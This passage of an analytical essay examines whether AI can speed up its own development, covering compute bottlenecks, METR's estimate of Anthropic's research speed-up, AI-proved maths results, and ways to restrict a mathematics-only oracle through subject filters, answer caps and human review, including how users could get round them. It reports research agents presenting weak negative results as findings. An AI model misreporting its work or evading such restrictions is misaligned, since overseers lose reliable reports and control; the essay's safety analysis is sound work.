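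The second half of Tadepalli's condition is that AI systems take over new kinds of research work fast enough that the tasks left to people don't delay the rest. Tadepalli estimates this from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, and gets a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. In simulations that varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of cases, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. When the loop failed, the reason was usually low efficiency, and efficiency growth was also the most uncertain input.

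Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI speeds up research. They measure AI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. They calculate that each extra point must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the loop to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. At that rate, research productivity doubles about every 8 points, rather than the 5 it would take at 15 per cent. They wrote in September 2026 that the gain per point had been rising, so the loop may get closer to the threshold.

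### Why better kernels cannot sustain the loop

In the growth formula, efficiency can rise forever, but some kinds of improvement have a ceiling. Better kernels can speed up a training run at 40 per cent of peak speed by at most a factor of 2.5, or 1.3 doublings. If they were the only source of progress, even a loop with a return of 1.3 would stop improving efficiency after about 15 months.

Most single improvements to kernels are too small to drive a feedback loop in which each gain helps find the next. AlphaEvolve's new rule for tile sizes shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. If 1 per cent more training had made the next search 1 per cent more productive, the next gain would have been 1.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

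By Amdahl's law, a source with no ceiling can run into the same problem when it improves only part of the work. Progress would speed up for a while as the oracle improved that part, then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think AI research is likely to have several.

Exact speed-ups as a group seem more likely to produce a short burst of progress than gains that keep compounding. The threefold gain that an oracle could have certified from 2012 to 2023 is 1.6 doublings, while Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold total is nearly 12. Nobody has found a similar limit on gains from new model designs or better training data, so lasting compounding would have to rely on these improvements, which people have to test by training models.

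### Can ideas replace experiments?

The growth formula treats research effort as one quantity, but AI research needs both thinking and compute for experiments. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, laboratories increase their compute per researcher by σ per cent. The two replace each other easily when σ is above 1, but when it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps progress, no matter how many researchers there are or how good they are.

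The usual formula for combining the two, with equal weights, is

research output = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

*K* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labour, both set to 1 at the start. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows and output can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). The table shows how much faster research becomes when labour grows and compute does not:

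| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 1.00 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no limit |

The equal weights are an assumption. A laboratory that already has more good ideas than it can test would gain less from extra labour.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58. If this estimate is right, better ideas could largely make up for a shortage of chips, and the loop would accelerate whenever *r* is above 1.

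Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that a useful test has to be close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that each test became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips got cheaper. Yet the companies spent a shrinking share of their money on staff, which suggests that labour could not replace experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which the theory rules out, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra ideas are worthless without extra experiments. The loop could then accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

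Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs used 10 per cent. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu say that the one for large experiments could be badly wrong.

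In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson gives several reasons to expect compute to be a weak bottleneck. The pessimists, at Epoch AI, had taken a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies that unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold. Davidson finds this implausibly low. Manufacturing data show what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become much smarter or think faster. AI researchers can also do things that have no clear equivalent in a factory, such as running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early.

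Davidson also argues that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that the experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen because training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips.

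This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but it does not show that small tests are enough for every improvement. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some of the largest gains are hard to see at small scale. The argument Davidson ranks roughly highest is that some ways of improving AI do not need compute-heavy experiments, so a shortage of compute blocks progress only if it blocks every route. Davidson settles on a σ between about 0.83 and 1. As the table shows, the exact value hardly matters with ten times the labour but matters a great deal later on. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

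Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the chess estimate, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil points out that for the software-only story to hold, the loop would have to keep going through many factors of ten before it fizzled out, with fixed compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence in that and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50 per cent.

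Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, analyze the extreme case where compute for experiments is the only thing that limits research. In that case, efficiency grows in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of that compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of efficiency, and more thinking cannot make up the difference. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity and acknowledge that it is contestable.

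### An oracle that runs no experiments

A restricted oracle adds to *L*, the thinking, but its users must supply *K*, the compute. Some of its answers still ease the shortage of compute. For instance, an exact speed-up reduces the compute that every experiment needs. But if the company uses the saving to make its largest model bigger, experiments near that size will need more compute again, and the company can run no more of them than before.

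Better suggestions also reduce the number of experiments needed, but this gain is limited too, because the success rate of new ideas can't exceed 100 per cent. If one in 20 of people's own ideas works, perfect judgement would raise the success rate by a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings. After that, the oracle could speed up research only by finding ideas that each bring a larger gain, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

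The users' own time is another limit. They have to write and debug the experimental code, run it and work out what went wrong, and a better oracle does not allow them to skip this work. Tadepalli's model gives an idea of what this costs. If AI can do at most a share *a* of research tasks, total research can never exceed what the people could do alone by more than a factor of

(1 − *a*)^(−1/(1 − 0.61)),

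where 0.61 is Tadepalli's central assumption for how easily one research task can replace another. If the oracle can do half the tasks, the limit is 5.9, however clever it becomes. If it can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370. For an unrestricted agent, *a* rises as the agent learns to do more. For a restricted oracle, the rules fix the highest value it can reach. As research approaches the limit, extra efficiency no longer adds much effort, and growth slows as it would with a team of fixed size.

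The loop probably dies out if people do all the testing, but the gains before then could still be large. Research at five times the normal speed for a few years would bring stronger AI much earlier, even if the speedup never became self-sustaining.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a leading company is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

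METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the company's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the 1.9 comes from an unusually slow starting period.

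METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but stressed how uncertain this was. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this guess in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Extra compute for experiments could still have contributed.

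A new type of model can also speed up progress for a while, even if people do all the research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up across the industry on three of four measures of AI capability, and that the change seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress among these models was two to three times as fast as among others.

Anthropic's own figures, like METR's, indicate a speedup. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Anthropic staff informally estimate that AI makes their own work about 12 times as productive (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

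A factor of 12 for staff and a factor of 2 for progress can both be right, as Cotra shows:

1. Capabilities grow because of both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. If labour and experiments are equally important, with σ equal to 1, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the labour.
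3. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so by now the company might need about ten times the labour.

Even a large increase in research labour may therefore bring only a modest increase in speed while compute for experiments is scarce. Nor does a doubled pace show that *r* is above 1, because a company with an *r* of 0.7 would also speed up when AI first multiplied its workforce, then slow down later unless that multiple kept growing. METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a year is too short to tell whether the acceleration is temporary or self-sustaining.

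### From agents to answers

METR assessed a company whose AI systems write code, run it, read the results and try again. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote most of it. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

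The timing of that increase is more useful for judging an oracle. Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Users of a restricted oracle would be back to copying and pasting. The timing suggests that much of the later gain came from letting the model act, but Claude was also much weaker in 2024, so the flat period does not prove that good answers alone would have had no effect.

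Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research resembles mathematics because it has measures that anyone can verify, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen. An agent with chips can take these measurements itself and use them to choose its next experiment, while an oracle has to wait for its users to report them.

METR's evidence may fit an oracle better than an agent in one respect. METR measured the speed-up on well-specified tasks, and most questions in mathematics are well specified. Real research is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on test scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of research task that their models can complete 80 per cent of the time. The forecasts were too high by factors of 33 and 41. An agent has to deal with the messy parts of research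 itself, while an oracle's users deal with most of them before they ask a question.

Anthropic also still depends on people to make the main decisions, including what to try, as an oracle's users would. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers saw early signs that this might change.

METR's public report does not divide the speed-up between ideas, coding and experiments, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the factor of 1.7 would remain if Claude only answered questions. The speed-up would probably be much smaller if people had to do the rest by hand. But most companies that could afford a powerful oracle would also have ordinary coding agents, which could turn the oracle's suggestions into code, run the tests and write the next question. The loop would then be nearly complete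 again, even though the oracle only answered questions.

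## Mathematics compared with other routes to faster AI progress

If coding agents can test whatever a restricted oracle suggests, new algorithms are roughly the most direct route to stronger AI, at least in terms of speed. A biology oracle's users would need a laboratory to test its suggestions. The same is mostly not true of theorems, so the objection that mathematics and computer science are an odd choice for the only subjects an oracle may discuss applies mainly to algorithms.

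### What happens between an answer and its effect

A new algorithm is the quickest route to faster AI progress because it runs on chips that a company already owns. That is why AlphaEvolve could test thousands of programs for Klarna within weeks.

A chip design can be as abstract as a mathematical result, like the circuit that AlphaEvolve simplified for Google, but a factory has to make the chip. Designing an advanced chip often takes years, and production usually takes another three months or more. The improvement reaches only the new chips. If these are 1.5 times as fast as the old ones and make up a fifth of a company's stock after a year, the whole stock is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1 times as fast. An algorithm with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1 would provide the same benefit as soon as engineers installed it.

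Protein designs have to be tested in a laboratory. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a test in which GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind five human proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets, though only 35 of the 322 designs (10.9 per cent) bound. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares this with the 19 per cent success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. OpenAI also used specialised models to generate the amino-acid sequences for its designs and to select which ones to test. GPT-6 did much better when it started from proteins that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound.

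Anthropic had run a larger test in August. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Claude models spent 24 to 48 hours on each design campaign, using open-source biology programs. Two outside laboratories then made and measured the proteins, and 354 of 1,320 bound. Claude had ranked its designs, but only 49 per cent of its first choices bound, so even these had to be tested in a laboratory to find out whether they worked. For one further target, the laboratories got no usable results for 120 designs because the target protein clumped during the test.

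Low success rates are less of a problem when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once. The waiting is harder to avoid. One of the laboratories grew the proteins in human cells, whose growth can't be rushed. A protein that binds is also still far from being a drug. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses clinical trials, which take years, as its example of a bottleneck that remains after AI has sped up discovery. A new drug also wouldn't speed up AI training. A new material for chips might, but it would first have to go through laboratory testing and then manufacturing.

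Nobody can quickly check whether an open-ended plan for AI research was any good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

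The agents proposed research directions much like the human authors' own, tested them on small or artificial data sets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. The study was small, the human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and stronger models have come out since. But these reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they were unusually well placed to judge the papers.

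The table shows roughly how often someone could test an answer, learn from the result and test a better one. The times for small and large training runs are for eight H100 chips. The other times are assumptions.

| What people test | Time for one test | Successive tests in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training method, on a model with 100 million parameters | 6 minutes | 87,600 |
| Training method, on a model with 10 billion parameters | 44 days | 8 |
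| Open-ended research plan, with expert review | 2 weeks | 26 |
| Protein | 3 weeks | 17 |
| Chip design | 18 months | under 1 |

On these figures, a large training test is slower than a protein test, but a rich company can shorten it by using more chips. With 800 chips instead of eight, working equally efficiently, the test would take about ten and a half hours instead of 44 days. Algorithms therefore lose much of their advantage for anyone who can't pay for the extra chips.

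The small tests are fast because they run entirely in software, not because they are abstract. Choosing better training text is a concrete task, but it also needs no factory or laboratory, and in Patel and Han's experiments it brought a larger gain than better training recipes. In a follow-up conversation on 24 November, Patel added that most improvements in public text collections came from better filters and better machine-written text, and that researchers could produce both without expertise in any field but machine learning. So at least one other route is as quick as algorithms, and a restricted oracle could help little with it.

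### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes problem is the best-documented example of what AI can do with a well-defined abstract problem. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

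On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. The proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth outside force. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, getting thinner and faster, while its total energy stays finite. A real fluid can't do this, so the equations no longer describe a real fluid at that point.

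OpenAI gives a fairly detailed account of how its agents got there:

1. On 1 September, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Clay problems. Some groups had to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others had to prove the opposite.
2. Staff also set some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction.
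3. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to the others.
5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents had the proof. Another 17 hours produced a version that Lean accepted.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. If 10,000 of them had worked the whole time, each would have written about 41 tokens a second. In *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview with Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, Patel compares the total to one person thinking full time for 4,000 years. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

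The effort began when OpenAI's staff heard a rumour that two of the Clay problems had been solved. They later worked out that it concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. By OpenAI's account, the two had actually solved a version of the Euler problem. Bostrom's idea hazard usually involves true information, but here even a garbled report that something was possible was enough for OpenAI to set thousands of agents to work on it. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from Alpöge and Buckmaster's use of its products helped to improve its models.

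For a restricted oracle, the problem's format matters more than the credit for solving it. Clay had published exact versions of the question, and Lean could check the answer, so the problem would pass any rule that allowed only mathematics. The theorem itself doesn't speed up AI development, because no training run solves the Navier–Stokes equations, and a proof that they can break down doesn't make a simulation faster. AI companies should care more that a system could prove it at all.

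### Patel's case for well-defined problems

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

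Patel thinks solving well-defined problems matters less in mathematics than in AI development. Mathematicians care about a conjecture largely because work on it may lead to new concepts, and the invention of group theory mattered far more than the answer to any one puzzle. AI companies mostly want a recipe that trains a better model or trains one for less. They don't need to know why it works, and Patel argues that the past decade and a half of deep learning has needed little new theory. Working through a long list of possible recipes would therefore be worth much more than doing the same with conjectures.

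Patel gives the transformer as an example. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes somebody could have invented it two years earlier, because people already knew that attention could carry information across long texts and make training easier to run in parallel. In mathematics, present systems are good at combining known ideas with great persistence.

The premise that deep learning needed little theory also weakens the case for treating theorems as dangerous. If the premise is true, proofs did little to speed up deep learning, and a machine that supplied more of them might not have changed much. Patel's argument is about the skill of systems that can run experiments, so it applies to an oracle only to the extent that the oracle's users run experiments for it.

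A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody has to define the score before AI can improve it, and that turning vague goals into scores nobody can game is most of the work. Patel replied that good scores already exist, such as the loss on unseen text, and that people can devise others, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. This is a good answer for pretraining but a weaker one for later training, because three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but clearly different abilities. Patel also concedes that present systems are very uneven, since GPT-6 can solve a Clay problem but can't do the job of Patel's video editor.

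### Who asks the questions

The philosopher Toby Ord published a more cautious reading of the same progress, *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, on 23 August, two weeks before the Navier–Stokes proof. He argues that proving is only one part of mathematics, and that choosing questions and opening new fields matter more. There are so many possible statements that a machine that went through them in order, and could prove any of them in a microsecond, would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out.

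Ord gives a rough estimate of how much a good question contributes. If a theorem takes 1,000 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true already contains 999 of them, and the answer adds one. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can find good questions. There are no good tests of this skill, so developers also lack a reward for training it.

The Navier–Stokes result fits Ord's view well. People had posed the question decades earlier, and OpenAI's staff decided which problems to attack and when to switch. Patel accepts this but draws the opposite conclusion, because AI solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics without needing the skill that Ord says it lacks.

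A good question in AI research stays useful for a very long time. "Which program reaches this loss with the least compute?" has been worth asking for over a decade, and every answer can be improved. Ord's point about numbers still applies to the answers, because most possible programs are useless and somebody has to guess which are worth testing. Agents can make these guesses when they get scores quickly. Kirgis and colleagues list several successes, including agents that beat a human baseline in a contest to train a small language model quickly.

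The same list illustrates what Kapoor and colleagues call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Their evidence that AI is weak on open-ended tasks is mainly the study with the two rejected papers, which all three of them helped to write. They take the automation of AI research seriously and plan to repeat the test with newer models. They agree with Patel about where AI is strong, but disagree about how much of AI research consists of tasks with easily checked answers.

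John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a reason to side with the sceptics for now. He says in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that research slows down wherever the models are weakest, for instance in judgement or in checking their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person therefore doesn't make its user a hundred times as productive.

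This weakness affects a restricted oracle less than an independent agent. The oracle's users choose the questions and judge the results, the parts the agents in the study did badly, and leave the well-defined part to the machine. However, the work can go no faster than people can think of good questions. This hardly limits a search with a fixed score, such as the search for faster kernels.

### Do mathematical answers speed up AI?

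The evidence that pure theorems speed up AI development is weak. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof settled two of the most famous problems in mathematics, but neither changed how AI models are trained. Theorems also tend to go unused for a long time. Ord mentions the geometry of curved spaces, developed in the 19th century and later found to describe gravity. Bernhard Riemann presented the general theory of this geometry in 1854, and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915.

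AI has shortened the time it takes to prove a theorem far more than the rest of the process. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) notes that AI may produce a proof in hours while people need years to absorb it. In the same article, the mathematician Benjamin Collas calls published theorems and proofs mere "residue" of the shared understanding that mathematicians seek. A company that wants a cheaper training run can do without that understanding, but somebody still has to notice that a theorem about one thing is useful for another. If AI is as good at connecting distant ideas as Patel believes, it may shorten the wait for someone to notice, and the historical record would be a poor guide.

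The mathematics of training has a better record. The μP rules for learning rates, for example, came from theory and lowered the loss of real models.

### Does training on mathematics produce good AI researchers?

This claim is about the system itself, regardless of what people ask it. It may well be true, and that would be worrying, because a company that built a model that was superb at mathematics and let it answer only mathematical questions could later give the same model access to a cluster of chips.

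The best evidence that skill in mathematics carries over to other subjects comes from reasoning models. Patel notes that developers first got these working on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and that they are now useful in many other areas. This shows only that a training method carries over to new subjects, which is a weaker claim. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says in the discussion with Patel that training on practice tasks already generalises to some extent. But he also says that people repeatedly expect an AI that can solve hard mathematics to change everything, and are disappointed when it does so and the impact is modest.

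Some evidence from the summer of 2026 points the other way. AI disproved the well-known unit distance conjecture in May, and in August OpenAI released ten more proofs in mathematics and computer science. That same month, Kirgis and colleagues reported that their research agents had failed. The systems may have differed, so this evidence is only suggestive. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model doesn't settle the matter either. It set records on benchmarks in mathematics and elsewhere, but those skills may have improved together without one causing the other. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model with equal compute, one on mathematics and the other on something else, and compare how well they do AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic can't replace that test, since Claude was trained on far more than mathematics.

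### Do computer science answers speed up AI?

The evidence is stronger for mathematics than for the other routes, as long as the answer is an algorithm that somebody can run during training. FlashAttention, Google's matrix kernel and Muon all saved time or compute on real models, and engineers could test each of them on the chips they already had. The gains range from 1 per cent for Gemini to the much larger improvement from the transformer.

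Many results in computer science would also be as remote from AI training as anything in number theory, including a proof that VP ≠ VNP and a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis.

The category "mathematics and computer science" therefore covers work with different risks, and moving the line between the two subjects would not change that. The polynomials that Amsel and colleagues found for Muon lowered a language model's loss, even though they belong to approximation theory, a branch of pure mathematics dating to the 19th century.

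## Restricting the questions and the answers

"Mathematics and computer science" is too broad a category to separate harmless questions from those that speed up training, so a designer might try narrower rules. The oracle could refuse questions from the subfields closest to training, or accept only statements that users wrote down in advance. The designer could instead limit the number and length of the answers, or have people review them before release.

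These rules treat the following three questions very differently:

- Is every even number above 2 the sum of two primes? (Christian Goldbach raised this conjecture in 1742.)
- Of all polynomials of the form *ax* + *bx*³, which has the smallest worst-case distance from 1 when *x* lies between 0.01 and 1?
- A network learns from *m* examples drawn independently from one source. How much higher can its error rate be on new examples from that source?

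The best polynomial is about 5.04*x* − 4.99*x*³, and Amsel and colleagues solved a longer version of this problem to improve Muon. The question about learning interests safety researchers, who want to know whether a model that behaved well in training will keep doing so. It also interests companies deciding how much data to buy.

### Excluding subfields

If the oracle refused any question in optimisation, learning theory or numerical linear algebra (the study of computing with matrices), it would refuse the question about learning but answer the one about primes. It would also answer the polynomial question, which belongs to approximation theory. An examiner who knew about Muon might object that engineers apply the polynomial to matrices, but no matrices appear in the question.

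This rule would have blocked much of the theory behind better training, including Muon's theorem about the fastest step and probably the μP rules for learning rates. It would have allowed FlashAttention, because that concerns memory traffic, and AlphaEvolve's heuristic for tile sizes. It would also have allowed the transformer, which belongs to none of the three subfields, so the designer would have to exclude machine learning by name as well.

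Subject labels are weak filters because they mostly record which field a question came from, not what people can do with the answer. Training a model means finding numbers that make a formula's value as small as possible, which people did long before computers existed. Cauchy described gradient descent in 1847 because he wanted to calculate the orbits of planets and comets. Written in symbols, his problem looks much like a training problem, and neither needs any AI vocabulary.

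A stricter filter would catch more training problems but also turn away more astronomers. If one question in 100 would help with training, and a filter refuses 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, then out of 10,000 questions it refuses 90 that would help and 990 that wouldn't. Eleven out of twelve refusals are therefore mistakes, and ten questions that would help still get through.

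A theorem's uses may also appear long after its proof. The number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory, and 37 years later three computer scientists used number theory to build RSA. Günther Schulz published the iteration behind Newton–Schulz in 1933 as a way to invert matrices. Muon, which uses a later version of it to train language models, appeared 91 years later, and no examiner in 1933 could have predicted that use.

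This rule mainly hurts people who have nothing to do with AI. Airlines use optimisation to plan timetables, and hospital scanners and weather forecasts depend on numerical linear algebra. The rule removes many of the oracle's most practical uses, while number theorists, whose questions are the least practical, would lose almost nothing.

### Proving only statements written in advance

Under this rule, users submit an exact statement and the oracle tries to prove it, much as in Alice's final design. This probably blocks more of the potential gain than any of the other rules. The oracle can't propose ideas of its own, so it could not have suggested the transformer, and nobody knows how to write "this design learns human text with less compute" as a theorem. The rule leaves mostly exact improvements, which by the rough estimate for 2012 to 2023 gave about a threefold gain, out of a total gain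 of several thousandfold.

The rule does little to prevent that threefold gain. An engineer can write down the claim that a new kernel returns the same matrix as the old one, and the oracle can prove it. Some proofs also contain an algorithm. Even if the designer releases only verdicts, patient users can piece together a short program one bit at a time.

"Which polynomial is best?" is not a statement, so users would have to supply a candidate, which a laptop can find instantly. By a classical theorem, a polynomial with two adjustable coefficients is the best one here exactly when its error reaches its greatest size at three points, with alternating signs. At 0.01, 0.58 and 1, the polynomial 5.04*x* − 4.99*x*³ is about 0.05, 1.95 and 0.05, so its errors from the target value of 1 are −0.95, +0.95 and −0.95. Somebody could have submitted the harder result by Amsel and colleagues as a single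 sentence, which states that the best choice in each round gives the best sequence overall.

The question about learning is harder to fit to this rule, because theorists often don't know the exact bound until they have a proof. They try to prove one bound, find that the argument supports only a weaker one, and change the claim. Under this rule they would have to submit one guess after another, and a failure wouldn't tell them whether the guess was false or just hard to prove.

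So the rule is most limiting in fields where the main work is finding the right statement, including much of alignment theory, as Bob complained in the dialogue. It would hardly affect a mathematician who already has a list of famous conjectures.

### Fewer and shorter answers

A length limit would stop the oracle from handing over anything as large as a trained model. But the mathematics that helps with training is often very short:

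| Answer | Approximate length in bits |
| --- | --- |
| Goldbach's conjecture, yes or no | 1 |
| The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter | 5 |
| The best cubic polynomial, with two 16-bit coefficients | 32 |
| Five rounds of polynomials for Muon, with 15 coefficients | 240 |
| A new optimiser, as a short program | up to 10,000 |
| Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, counting only one bit per line | 17 million |

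A 1,000-bit cap on answers would block the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has no effect on training, but allow the polynomials. The answer to the learning question would be a short formula for the bound, without its proof. The missing proof would matter more to a safety researcher who needs to know which assumptions the bound depends on than to a company that can test the formula on its own models.

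Mathematicians would lose the most, because they want proofs and the cap removes them. Someone who is already 99 per cent sure that Goldbach's conjecture is true gets, on average, only 0.08 bits of information from a correct verdict.

Limiting the number of answers is a less targeted restriction. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, which would take about 37 years to answer at ten a year. If the owner sold each year's ten answers to the highest bidders, companies with billion-dollar training runs could easily outbid mathematics departments. Those ten answers might then do more for AI development than ten picked at random from the 372. The limit would also have to cover all users together, since they can share what they learn.

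### Reviewing and delaying answers

Human reviewers can consider an answer's likely uses, which a rule based only on subject or length would miss. They could release a proof of Goldbach's conjecture quickly. Before Muon appeared in 2024, they would probably have released the polynomials too. Even well-informed reviewers would find it hard to decide whether to release the learning bound, because it has uses in both safety and training.

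Review is slow and needs rare expertise. A single reviewer who spent one working day on each answer would need about a year and a half to review 372 answers. The people best able to recognise a useful training method mostly work for AI companies, and as reviewers they would see every answer before their competitors did.

Governments have some experience with this kind of control. Notes to *Article VIII*, part of a draft treaty from MIRI, describe the American "born secret" doctrine for nuclear weapons, under which information can be secret as soon as somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech. American officials have also put secrecy orders on hundreds of patents related to cryptography,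 and these orders are probably the closest precedent for withholding mathematics.

Delaying every answer by a fixed time takes less judgement, but it gains little when progress elsewhere is fast. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, an improvement with a compute-equivalent gain of *G* is worth

ln *G* / ln *g*

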